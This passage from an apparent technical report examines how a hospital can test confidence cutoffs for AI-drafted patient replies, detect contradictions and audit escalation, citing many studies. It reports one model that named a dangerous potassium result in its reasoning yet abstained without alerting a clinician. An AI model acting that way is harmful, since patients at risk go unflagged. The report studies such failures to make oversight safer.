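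Brom and Li (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found an even larger gap with models of the same kind. In each of 190 evaluations, they drew thousands of samples and checked whether the resulting cutoffs met the target as often as promised. Cutoffs chosen by their observed error rate fell short in 147 evaluations, and those chosen by Learn Then Test in none.

### How to test a cutoff

The hospital can guard against lucky samples by following these steps for each class:

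1. Set the target error rate α and the acceptable chance δ of approving a cutoff that exceeds it. For 95% confidence, δ is 5%.
2. List the candidate cutoffs before looking at the test data.
3. Collect drafts that played no part in training the model, fitting the trust estimate or choosing the candidates, and have clinicians mark each one right or wrong.
4. For each cutoff, count the accepted drafts, n, and the wrong ones among them, k.
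5. Divide δ by the number of cutoffs to correct for having tried several. Call the result δ′.
6. Calculate an upper bound U on each cutoff's error rate. This is the rate at which a sample of n drafts would contain k or fewer errors with a probability of only δ′:

   Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ′.

7. Of the cutoffs with U ≤ α, keep the one that accepts the most drafts. If none passes, accept nothing in this class.

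Suppose the hospital has 1,200 checked drafts from the middle class, a target of 2% and five candidate cutoffs. At 95% confidence, δ′ is 1%. (The counts are invented.)

| Cutoff | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 400 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | Yes |
| 0.95 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% | 1.6% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 900 | 8 | 0.9% | 1.9% | Yes |
| 0.85 | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% | 2.5% | No |
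| 0.80 | 1,100 | 21 | 1.9% | 3.1% | No |

The observed error rates at all five cutoffs meet the target, so the hospital would choose 0.80 if it considered only those rates. But the true error rate at that cutoff could plausibly be as high as 3.1%. Using the test, the hospital chooses 0.90 instead and accepts 200 fewer drafts.

This procedure is a version of the method in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which was developed for a wide range of error measures. For each cutoff, the method tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above α. It rejects that hypothesis and approves the cutoff only if a sample with so few errors would be improbable under it. The guarantee holds for any model and any trust estimate. With a poor trust estimate, the method approves fewer cutoffs, but it isn't more likely to approve one with an error rate above α.

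The 95% applies to the procedure for approving a cutoff, not to any single draft. If many hospitals each drew their own sample, at most 5% of them would approve a cutoff with an error rate above the target. The test covers only accepted drafts, so the hospital has to test separately how well its reviewers handle the rest.

Dividing δ by the number of cutoffs makes each test very strict when there are many cutoffs. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe testing the cutoffs in a fixed order instead, from the most cautious to the most permissive, and stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%. In the example, this lowers the bound for the 0.85 cutoff from 2.5% to 2.2%, but the cutoff still fails. A very cautious cutoff may accept too few drafts to pass, which would end the search at once. Messoudi and Mansar avoided this by skipping any cutoff that accepted too few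 cases.

MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from an open-source Python library, shows how testing cutoffs can lead to more abstention. It simulates a model that judges whether answers contain invented facts and abstains when its score falls between two cutoffs. At least 80% of the answers it flags should contain invented facts. With the cutoffs that looked best on the sample, the model never abstained and narrowly met the target on new data, with 81.6% of its flags correct. With the tested cutoffs, it abstained on 7.7% of answers and 88.0% of its flags were correct.

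### Limiting the average loss

Conformal risk control is a related method that limits the average loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the most permissive setting that satisfies

(n / (n + 1)) · R̂ + B / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is now the size of the whole sample, R̂ is the average loss in it, and B is the largest possible loss. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

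The guarantee requires that a stricter cutoff never increases the loss. Selective risk does not meet this condition. In the table of ten drafts at the start, raising the cutoff from 0.75 to 0.97 increased selective risk from 12.5% to 50%. If the loss can rise like this, the method's actual risk can come close to the maximum loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such cases.

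The hospital could instead count a loss of 1 whenever the gate accepts a wrong draft, and 0 for every other draft, including those it withholds. Raising the cutoff can then never increase the loss. The formula becomes (accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1). At a cutoff of 0.80, this gives 22 / 1,201, or 1.8%, so the cutoff that failed the earlier test now passes.

The new guarantee is weaker in two ways. It limits released errors as a share of all drafts, so if a gate accepts only a tenth of the drafts, released errors could be 2% of all drafts but 20% of the accepted ones. It also holds only on average over possible samples, so some samples could lead to a cutoff with a 3% error rate as long as others lead to 1%. Learn Then Test is therefore a better choice for the strictest class.

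Both methods assume that future cases will resemble the test cases. Learn Then Test treats test and future cases as independent draws from the same distribution, while conformal risk control requires only that their order carries no information. Ten messages from one patient about the same tablets are weaker evidence than ten messages from different patients, so the hospital should sample one message per patient.

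### How many drafts a test needs

If a cutoff's error rate is α, the chance of finding no errors in n accepted drafts is (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 5%, so the hospital needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

For an error rate below 1%, that is 299 accepted drafts without an error. For a rate below 0.1%, it is 2,995. Any error increases the number:

| Errors found | Accepted drafts needed to show a rate below 1% | Accepted drafts needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
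|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

These figures are for a single cutoff. Testing five cutoffs, with the correction for trying several, raises the minimums from 299 to 459 drafts and from 2,995 to 4,603. A good gate can also fail a test of the minimum size. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 drafts without an error.

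The hospital can collect test cases by running the gate silently, with nurses still reading every draft, and recording which drafts it would have accepted. If 100 messages a day fall in the strictest class and the gate would accept 40 of the drafts, collecting 299 accepted drafts takes about a week and collecting 2,995 takes about 75 days. At three minutes each, checking 2,995 drafts takes clinicians about 150 hours.

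The strictest classes often have the least data, because dangerous cases are rare and a high cutoff accepts few of them. Suppose the hospital wants a separate class for possible allergic reactions, and the gate accepts one such draft a day. Collecting 299 drafts would take ten months, and 2,995 would take more than eight years. The model would probably change several times before the test ended.

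The hospital could loosen the target, since an error limit of 5% needs only 59 drafts without an error, but the rarity of the class doesn't make an error less harmful. Merging the class with a larger one would make the test easier to pass but hide the errors that matter most. Invented test messages may not resemble real ones. Unless the hospital can collect enough real cases, it should escalate the whole class.

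### Weak classes behind an overall guarantee

*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) shows how an overall test can hide a weak class. Its method, CERTA, decides when a compressed language model can stand in for the full-precision version, which needs much more memory. The compressed model handles a case if its preference for one answer over the other is strong enough. Otherwise, the case goes to the full model.

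The CERTA study tested 11 models on 2,500 clinical verification decisions, built from published summaries of 2,484 patients. In each decision, the model accepted or rejected a piece of information extracted from a summary, such as the name of a disease. The study used half of the decisions to set the cutoffs, applying Learn Then Test with 50 candidate cutoffs and 90% confidence, and the other half to test them. No patient appeared in both halves.

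With one cutoff for all decisions, every model met the 5% target for disagreement overall. But when the compressed version of OpenBioLLM-70B rejected something, the full model disagreed 17.4% of the time. Rejections made up only about 7% of the compressed version's decisions, so they added little more than one percentage point to its overall disagreement rate. In six of the 11 models, the disagreement rate for either accept or reject decisions exceeded the target.

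Lazem and Teahan then gave each type of decision its own cutoff. Three models could not pass the test for rejections at any cutoff, so CERTA sent all their rejections to the full model:

| Model | Rejections available to set the cutoff | Lowest rate the test could have shown with no disagreements | Why no cutoff passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 4 | 82.2% | Too few cases |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 91 | 7.3% | Too few cases |
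| MMed-Llama-3.1-70B | Enough for the target | 4.7% | Too many disagreements |

The remedy depends on why a model failed. OpenBioLLM-70B might pass with more data, but MMed-Llama-3.1-70B had enough cases and failed because it disagreed with its full version too often. Across the 11 models, the separate cutoffs sent between 1.1% and 20.2% of all decisions to the full model.

CERTA certifies that the compressed model agrees with the full model, not that either is correct. If both wrongly accept a diagnosis, CERTA counts the decision as a success. Lazem and Teahan also compared the models with human annotations on separate tasks, and found only a weak relationship between how many decisions CERTA certified and how well compression preserved accuracy. A hospital that used a stronger model to mark its test drafts would likewise mark errors as correct when both models made them.

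CERTA groups cases by the compressed model's own decision, which is available when the system has to choose a cutoff. The hospital should likewise sort its test drafts with the gate's classifier. If the classifier wrongly labels a draft containing advice about medicines as practical information, the error then counts against the practical class, under which the gate would have released the draft.

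### Unequal effects on groups of people

Testing each risk class separately can still miss high error rates in particular groups of patients. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) compared groups within five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Withholding the least confident answers raised average accuracy on all five, but accuracy rose only slightly for some groups and fell for others.

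On a language task, the models were initially correct on 65% of cases in the worst-served group and 77% in the next worst. When they answered only the half of all cases where they were most confident, accuracy rose to 75% and 95%, so the gap grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On a task of recognising hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst-served group fell as the models withheld more answers.

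Raising the cutoff can increase a group's selective risk when the model is confidently wrong about that group. Suppose 60 of 100 drafts for one group are correct, and a higher cutoff withholds 30 correct drafts and 10 wrong ones. Of the 60 drafts that remain, 30 are wrong, so the group's selective risk rises from 40% to 50%, even if the same cutoff lowers the average for all patients.

One of the medical datasets in the study shows how such confidence can arise. The models had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It may then miss the condition in patients without a tube, who are the ones most likely to be undiagnosed and untreated.

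Training the models to perform about equally well across groups before any withholding largely fixed the problem, because higher cutoffs then improved accuracy in every group. This requires knowing each training case's group, which hospitals may not record.

Language differences can have a similar effect. Brom and Li set a cutoff on English requests so that a commercial model, Jev, would be right in at least 95% of the cases it decided alone. When they applied the same cutoff to 51 other combinations of language and region, the model met that target in only 8. So a hospital that tests its gate on English messages can't assume it will be safe for patients who write in other languages.

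Testing every group separately takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% in all ten language groups, the hospital would need 528 accepted drafts from each group with no errors, or 5,280 in total, compared with 299 for a single test. For smaller groups, it could publish the error rate with its upper bound and escalate more drafts until it has enough evidence. It should also compare how often each group's messages go to review, because patients whose drafts the gate rarely accepts will wait longer for a reply.

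### Changes in the case mix

A cutoff can start to fail even if the model and the kinds of questions patients ask stay the same. Suppose 90% of the accepted drafts in a class concern familiar medicines and have an error rate of 0.5%. The other 10% concern a new medicine and have an error rate of 10%. The overall rate is 1.45%, within a target of 2%. If the new medicine becomes popular and its share rises to 20%, the overall rate rises to 2.4%.

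Separate cutoffs protect against this kind of change because a shift in the proportions does not alter the error rate within each type. Lazem and Teahan tested this by varying the mix of accept and reject decisions. When the mix differed from the original sample, CERTA could exceed its target with a single cutoff but stayed within it with separate cutoffs.

Separate cutoffs do not help if errors become more common within a type. Brom and Li found that ordinary typing mistakes were enough to break a guarantee based on clean text. They also collected about 6,000 new test items, on which Learn Then Test's guarantee held in only four of six cases. It held in all 190 of their evaluations that used samples matching the test data, but real messages may match less closely.

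The usual remedy is to repeat the test on recent cases. In Brom and Li's experiments with changing data, resetting the cutoff each period met the guarantee more often when the model's accuracy was getting worse. But if the hospital runs a test with 95% confidence every month, the chance that at least one of a year's 12 tests passes a bad cutoff could be as high as 46%. The hospital can use a smaller δ each month, but it then has to check more drafts.

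Nobody checks accepted drafts in routine work, so the hospital has to keep sending a random sample of them to clinicians to get data for these tests. Besides running its scheduled tests, it should retest as soon as it changes the model, the prompt or the patients it serves.

### Limits on certifying generated text

Some targets are out of reach without withholding many outputs. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for the minimum. If a share μ of all outputs is wrong and the target α is lower, the gate must withhold at least

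(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. The best possible gate would accept every correct output and then add wrong ones until it reached the target. With 70 correct drafts, 30 wrong ones and a target of 10%, it could accept the 70 and about 8 of the wrong drafts, so it would have to withhold about 22. Real gates withhold more because their trust estimates rank outputs imperfectly.

Kotte tested six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on tasks such as finding names in text, answering questions and extracting data into a fixed format. Of the 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target with targets no looser than 20%, between 51 and 80 had a cutoff that passed, depending on the statistical bound. Nearly all of these were in settings where the loss varied little from case to case, such as data extraction, where the average loss was about 3%.

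Newer models make fewer errors, so they may now meet more of these targets. When a target is still out of reach, more test data or a better formula can't remove the minimum. The hospital can instead improve the drafting model, accept a looser target or withhold more drafts.

Kotte's tasks have reference answers, so errors are easy to count. But a reply to a patient can be accurate and still be incomplete or alarming, so the hospital has to define an error before the test begins. The guarantee then depends on how accurately clinicians mark the drafts. If they miss 30% of errors and never mark a correct draft as wrong, a certified error rate of 1% means a true rate of up to about 1.4%.

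A guarantee can also fail when the gate is used on a new kind of text. Kotte set cutoffs on one dataset and applied them to another with a target error rate of 10%, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 trials. A method that adjusts the cutoff after each known outcome had reduced failures from 15 to 1 in 25 trials when the data changed gradually, but it also failed in 14 of 16 trials on new datasets. Between 40% and 84% of the outputs on the new data were wrong, so any gate would have had to withhold at least a third of them to meet the target.

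Another monitor never exceeded the target in the 16 trials. It released outputs only while the evidence so far supported a low enough error rate, and on easier data it still released 65–97% of them. But it needed feedback on whether every output was correct, including those it withheld. Kotte proves that a method that gets feedback only on the outputs it releases cannot guarantee the target under arbitrary changes, unless it releases nothing. A hospital using this monitor would therefore have to check every draft, which is the work the gate is supposed to save.

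## Finding contradictions

A gate whose cutoff passes every test can still accept an occasional confident error, such as the dizziness draft. A contradiction check can catch some of these errors, but the hospital needs to know which conflicts it can find and how often it raises a false alarm.

### Kinds of contradiction

What the hospital should do about a contradiction depends largely on where the two conflicting statements come from.

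| Where the statements are | Hospital example | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Within one draft | One paragraph tells the patient to keep taking her tablets, and another tells her to stop until she has seen a doctor | Write a new draft |
| In the draft and a source | The draft gives her usual dose as 5 mg, and her message gives it as 10 mg | Find out how reliable the source is |
| In two sources | Her message gives the dose as 10 mg, and her medication list gives it as 5 mg | Ask her or the pharmacy |
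| In a new record and an old one | A clinic letter from Monday says 10 mg, and a list from March says 5 mg | Compare the dates |
| In the results of separate models or checks | One verifier approves the draft, and another rejects it | Find out what each one relied on |

Some apparent contradictions disappear once the context is clear. Doses of 5 mg in March and 10 mg on Monday can both be correct, and so can two leaflets that recommend different doses for younger and older patients. *BioDivergence* (2026) describes a pilot in which a language model compared 100 pairs of claims from biomedical abstracts. The model found a direct contradiction in one pair and a conflict that depended on context in 37. The labels came from a model rather than experts, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

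### Missing evidence and refuted claims

A claim that no source mentions is unsupported but not contradicted. If the patient says she has started taking a herbal remedy that her record does not list, the record has a gap but does not conflict with what she said. The hospital may still want a nurse to look at it.

Gaps can be much more common than contradictions. In *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared what patients tell a coaching assistant with their health records. Of the 205 discrepancies their system found in constructed scenarios, it classified 176 as gaps and 29 as contradictions.

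Counting missing information as a contradiction can produce many flags. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 105 real hospital notes with the structured tables in the same patients' records. They labelled an item inconsistent whenever the tables did not support it, and found 2,195 inconsistent items out of 8,042, or about 21 per note. A gate that escalated every such item would escalate almost every note.

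A reliable source may also plainly refute a claim. If the pharmacy's record shows that the patient collected 10 mg tablets on Monday, the draft's 5 mg is wrong and the system can correct it. The case is harder if two sources disagree and neither is clearly more reliable.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) separates missing evidence from refutation when checking scientific claims. Its method splits a claim into conditions and marks each as supported, contradicted or missing. If the evidence contradicts any critical condition, the method labels the claim refuted. If nothing contradicts the critical conditions but at least one lacks support, it returns "not enough information".

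This method can label a conflict between sources as a refutation. If the medication list supports the 5 mg dose with a score of 0.95 and the patient's message contradicts it with a score of 0.97, the method marks the dose as contradicted because it gives contradiction priority. Its confidence in that condition is the difference between the scores, only 0.02, which would normally lead it to abstain. But its overall confidence is that of the clearest critical condition, so a second condition with a clear result could raise the overall confidence enough to prevent abstention. A hospital gate should therefore report "the sources disagree" as a separate result.

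Definitions of contradiction also differ in how they treat certainty. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) instructs a checking model to count a claim as contradicted if it states as fact something the reference raises only as a possibility. A strict definition would not count "she has pneumonia" as contradicting "she may have pneumonia", because both can be true. The broader definition makes sense in medicine, where an overconfident diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment, but it will produce more flags. Two detectors' error rates are comparable only if both detectors use the same definition.

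### How a detector works

Most detectors follow roughly these steps:

1. Split the text into separate claims. The draft's advice to continue with "your usual 5 mg" contains two claims: that the patient's usual dose is 5 mg, and that she should keep taking it.
2. Pair claims on the same subject. The draft's claim about her dose goes with the doses in her message and her medication list, but not with her date of birth.
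3. Classify each pair as agreeing, conflicting or unrelated. Many systems use a natural language inference (NLI) model for this, a model trained to judge whether one statement implies or contradicts another.
4. Check dates, units and negation. "Two 5 mg tablets" agrees with "10 mg", and "no dizziness since Monday" conflicts with "dizzy since Monday" although most of the words are the same.

An error in the first step, extracting information from the conversation, can make the later steps useless. Pugh and colleagues wrote 243 scenarios that each contained a discrepancy. Their system found 84.4% of the discrepancies when it received accurate summaries of what the patients had said, but only 70.8% when it had to extract that information from the conversations itself. For example, it sometimes merged a remark about a medicine into a general note about the patient's lifestyle and lost the name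 of the drug.

Dates matter because notes often describe the past or future, while the tables cover the current hospital stay. The system that Kwon and colleagues built discards past and planned events before it compares anything. Without this filter, its precision fell from 72% to 63%, while its recall rose only from 77% to 80%. (Precision here is the share of the items it extracted that it labelled correctly, and recall is the share of the annotators' items that it labelled correctly. Both include items that agree.)

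Old information is not always less reliable, however. Pugh and colleagues instruct their model to give less weight to a two-year-old medication list but to trust a recorded allergy regardless of its age.

Checks on numbers and negation also make a large difference. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) tested a system that identifies which statements in a clinical summary the patient's record supports. With all its checks, precision was 89% and recall about 82%. These fell to 75% and 66% without the number check, and to 80% and 71% without the negation check.

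### Contradictions lost by filtering

Checking a draft with 10 claims against a record with 500 entries means comparing 5,000 pairs. To save time, many systems compare only the pairs with similar wording, but this can miss contradictions.

*Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) measured the loss in companies' privacy policies. It looked for promises that the same policy undermines elsewhere, such as a promise not to sell personal data followed by a statement that the company discloses identifiers to advertisers. Both statements may be literally true, so this definition of contradiction is looser than the hospital's.

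The 123 policies from 2026 contained 95,585 possible pairs of a promise and a practice. Filters on topic, wording and other features reduced these to 3,965, and a natural language inference (NLI) model flagged 704 of them. In the first run, only flagged pairs with a similarity of at least 0.5 could go to a panel of three language models for a final verdict. Brackin later repeated the analysis with different models and sent every flagged pair to the panel.

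| Policies collected in | Confirmed at or above the cutoff | Confirmed below the cutoff | Share of all confirmed pairs below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58 of 422 (13.7%) | 97 of 755 (12.8%) | 63% |
| 2026 | 29 of 348 (8.3%) | 27 of 486 (5.6%) | 48% |

For the older policies, flagged pairs below the cutoff were almost as likely to be contradictions as those above it. The filter saved work but discarded most of the contradictions the panel could have confirmed.

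The NLI model made errors in both directions. In an early pilot, it missed 89% of the contradictions the panel confirmed. In the first full run, the panel unanimously rejected 562 pairs that the model had scored above 0.95 for contradiction. No independent experts checked the panel's verdicts, so these figures measure the model's disagreement with the panel rather than its true error rate.

Filtering by wording is especially risky in medicine. *MedBeads* (2026) notes that a lab result may share no words with the medicine whose safety it affects, while a retracted diagnosis can still closely match a question about it. If a draft recommends ibuprofen and a blood test shows failing kidneys, a similarity filter might never pair the two. For advice about medicines, the hospital should instead pair entries using fixed links between each drug and the conditions, allergies and test results that affect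 its safety.

### Error rates in recent studies

A detector trained for one narrow task can be very accurate. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes one that compares X-ray reports with the evidence supplied with them. It flagged 97.7% of the inconsistent items in its main test and 0.6% of the consistent ones.

General-purpose models have done worse on longer texts. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-4o on finding documents that contradict themselves. Depending on the method, GPT-4o found 67–79% of them, and 64–82% of its flags were correct.

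About half of the texts in both tests contained an inconsistency, which makes the flags look more reliable than they would be in practice. Suppose that only 10 of the hospital's 1,000 daily drafts contain a contradiction and that the detectors' error rates stay the same:

| Detector | Contradictions found, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 990 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained X-ray detector | 9.8 | 6 | 62% |
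| GPT-4o, most precise method | 6.7 | 143 | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o, method that found the most | 7.9 | 294 | 2.6% |

With GPT-4o, nurses would receive more than 20 false alarms for each real contradiction. The detector's false alarm rate therefore helps determine whether a flag should override a high trust estimate.

The F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall, can hide this problem. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 open models on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence, only one of which contained an error. A model that guesses at random gets both notes right in about 25% of pairs, and 13 of the 15 models did worse. Yet many had moderate F1 scores. If half the notes contain errors, a model that flags every note gets an F1 score of 0.67, even though it never gets both notes in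 a pair right.

The models often found the relevant sentence but misjudged it. In most of the pairs where a model flagged both the faulty note and its corrected version, it had pointed to the sentence containing the error in the faulty note. The hospital can test its own detector the same way, with pairs of drafts that are identical except for the dose.

### An audit of escalation in healthcare agents

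Detecting a conflict helps only if the system then takes the right action. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, tested this with 400 synthetic episodes. They wrote 40 scenarios covering four tasks: updating records, finding evidence, answering patients' messages and directing calls to a nurse line. Each scenario had two wordings and five versions:

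- a clean version with complete information
- one with a crucial fact missing
- one with an outdated summary placed after newer information
- one with a conflict, either between sources or between a patient's reassurances and worrying findings
- one in which a danger sign arrived after the request.

In each episode, a model had to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate, and state its confidence. The researchers tested five open-weight models with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters. They used 80 episodes for tuning and 320 for testing, of which 100 required escalation. A correct decision about whether to escalate earned one point, an unnecessary escalation lost one, and a missed escalation lost five.

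For the results in the table, the researchers prompted the models to look for missing, outdated and conflicting information and warned them that missed escalations were worse than unnecessary ones. The last two columns show the results with a simple controller added to the same models.

| Model | Correct action, clean cases | Correct action, conflicting cases | Missed escalations | Missed with the controller | Unnecessary escalations with the controller |
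|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 0% | 97% | 16% | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 41% | 90% | 16% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 12% | 46% | 16% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 84% | 48% | 12% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 78% | 32% | 24% | 7% |

High accuracy on clean cases did not carry over to conflicts. The two smaller Qwen models usually answered as if the conflict did not exist, although they were 91% and 94% accurate on outdated summaries. Gemma did better on conflicts than on clean cases because it tended to ask for clarification, which was often acceptable when the information conflicted but unnecessary when it was complete.

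Some models described a danger but did not act on it. In one episode, a patient's potassium was low in the morning, but a newer result was dangerously high and carried a note that the sample might be damaged. Gemma identified the danger in its written reason but abstained, with a stated confidence of 0.95. Nobody would have given a potassium supplement on its advice, but the abstention would not have alerted a clinician that the patient might be in danger.

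The models' stated confidence did not help route the cases. It averaged between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model, and was almost as high for wrong decisions as for right ones. When Zheng and colleagues tuned a rule that used only confidence, the best version left every model's decisions unchanged.

The controller worked better because it looked for specific warning signs. It calculated a risk score

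R = w₁(1 − c) + w₂C + w₃M + w₄H,

where c is the model's stated confidence and the weights w come from the tuning episodes. C, M and H are each 1 if the text contains phrases that suggest a conflict, missing information or a high-risk symptom, and 0 otherwise. Above an upper threshold, the controller escalated the case. Between two thresholds, it replaced an answer with a request for clarification.

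The controller improved the score of all five models, but the strongest gained least. For Qwen3.5-9B, it caught eight more of the 100 required escalations and added 12 unnecessary ones, which is worthwhile only if a missed escalation is more than twice as bad as an unnecessary one. The gain disappeared when the researchers counted only episodes with a single acceptable action. Using confidence did not consistently help, since rules based only on the warning signs did as well as the full controller for four models and better for Qwen3.5-9B.

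The phrase matching also failed when the wording changed. Zheng and colleagues took 30 phrases that triggered the three detectors and reworded them, such as changing "does not match" to "is inconsistent with". The detectors caught all 30 original phrases and none of the paraphrases. A method that compares meanings detected six of the ten paraphrased conflicts, but the researchers did not test how often it would raise false alarms. The phrase detectors did raise false alarms, and one found the symptom "arm numb" in the words "pharmacy, lot number".

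One author wrote the reference labels, and no clinician checked them. The test episodes came from only 32 scenarios, and whoever wrote the detectors' phrase lists knew those scenarios, which probably made the controller look better than it would on real messages. The study included no frontier model, so its rates of missed escalation do not describe the best current systems. Still, the results give hospitals good reason to test escalation separately from accuracy and to include paraphrases in the test.

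### Stronger models with conflicting evidence

Larger models cope much better with conflicts, but they still make dangerous errors. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used their SaFE-Scale approach to test 34 models with up to 685 billion parameters on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Each model answered once with a clinician's explanation that supported the correct answer, and once with the same explanation plus a distracting or partly conflicting sentence.

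| Average across 34 models | Clean evidence | One sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 94.1% | 92.5% |
| High-risk errors | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| High-risk errors made with high confidence | 1.6% | 2.3% |

A high-risk error is a wrong answer that could plausibly harm a patient if someone acted on it. The added sentence barely reduced accuracy but increased these errors by about a third. Average confidence in high-risk errors, measured by how consistently a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, rose from 85% to 88%. About two thirds of the high-risk errors with conflicting evidence had a confidence of at least 80%, so a gate with that cutoff would have released them.

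This was a mild test because the evidence still contained an explanation of the right answer. A hospital's sources may disagree without such an explanation, so error rates there could be higher. The models also had to choose an option and could not escalate.

If the documents are wrong, even a strong model may follow them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and other models on health questions accompanied by helpful or misleading documents. On one set of questions, helpful documents raised GPT-5's accuracy from 86.3% to 94.8%. Deliberately false documents produced the lowest accuracy in every model. A draft that repeats a false document agrees with its source, so the gate has to compare sources with each other as well as with the draft.

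Newer models do not always detect more conflicts. When Pugh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 in their system, the share of discrepancies it found in conversations fell from 70.8% to 56.4%. GPT-5.4 summarised the conversations more faithfully but reported discrepancies less readily. Current frontier models are stronger than any in these tests and may do better.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

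A hospital could ask a second model to answer the same question and treat agreement as a sign that the draft is correct. This works well only if the models make different mistakes.

Suppose that two models are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1%. Even if they always made the same mistake in those cases, an answer they agreed on would have about a 1.2% chance of being wrong. Now suppose that whenever the first model is wrong, the second makes the same mistake 60% of the time. Both are then wrong on 6% of questions and right on 86%, so an answer they agree on has a 6.5% chance of being wrong. Agreement has reduced the risk only from 10% to 6.5%. Disagreement is much more informative, because the first model is wrong in half of the cases where the two differ. (These figures are invented.)

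Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, which is the classification step of a contradiction detector. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

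When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The models also shared a tendency to report contradictions where most people saw none, so a panel of them could agree on a false alarm. Kohli deliberately included sentences that people interpret differently and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the "errors" are reasonable readings.

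The same pattern appears in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got six of 46 hard science questions wrong, and that the errors GPT-4.1 shared with the Claude models tended to be confident.

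Asking one model many times adds even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates from small models. Thirty estimates from different models contained about as much information as 1.65 independent ones, and thirty from a single model typically contained about as much as 1.08. The shared errors could come from similar training texts, badly written questions or mistakes in the answer key.

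Giving models the same documents can also make them more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Wind and colleagues combined Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1 in a majority vote. Giving all three the same retrieved documents lowered the vote's error rate from 14.5% to 13%, but raised the share of questions on which all three chose the same wrong answer from 7% to 9%. A gate that accepted only unanimous answers would therefore have released more errors with the documents than without them.

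A second check is therefore more useful if it draws on different information, such as the pharmacy's record or the label on the patient's box.

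## When a contradiction should override a high score

When a check finds a contradiction, the hospital's override rule sends the case to a nurse, however high the trust estimate. The hospital could instead let the contradiction lower the trust estimate and then apply the usual cutoff. The two designs differ only when other evidence keeps the estimate above the cutoff, so the hospital has to decide whether to ever accept a draft despite a contradiction.

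### How averaging hides a fault

Suppose a draft makes five claims, and a checking model rates how well the patient's record supports each one. Four claims score 0.97. The fifth, the dose, scores 0.05 because the record contradicts it. The average is 0.79, just below the hospital's original cutoff of 0.80 for practical information. One more well-supported claim, such as the clinic's opening hours, would raise the average to 0.82.

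The table compares the average with three other ways of combining the scores.

| Claims in the draft | Mean | Product | Minimum | Override rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.97 | No effect |
| 4 at 0.97, 1 at 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Escalate |
| 50 at 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.97 | No effect |
| 49 at 0.97, 1 at 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Escalate |

With 50 claims, the wrong dose hardly affects the average, and the draft passes even the original cutoff of 0.95 for advice about medicines.

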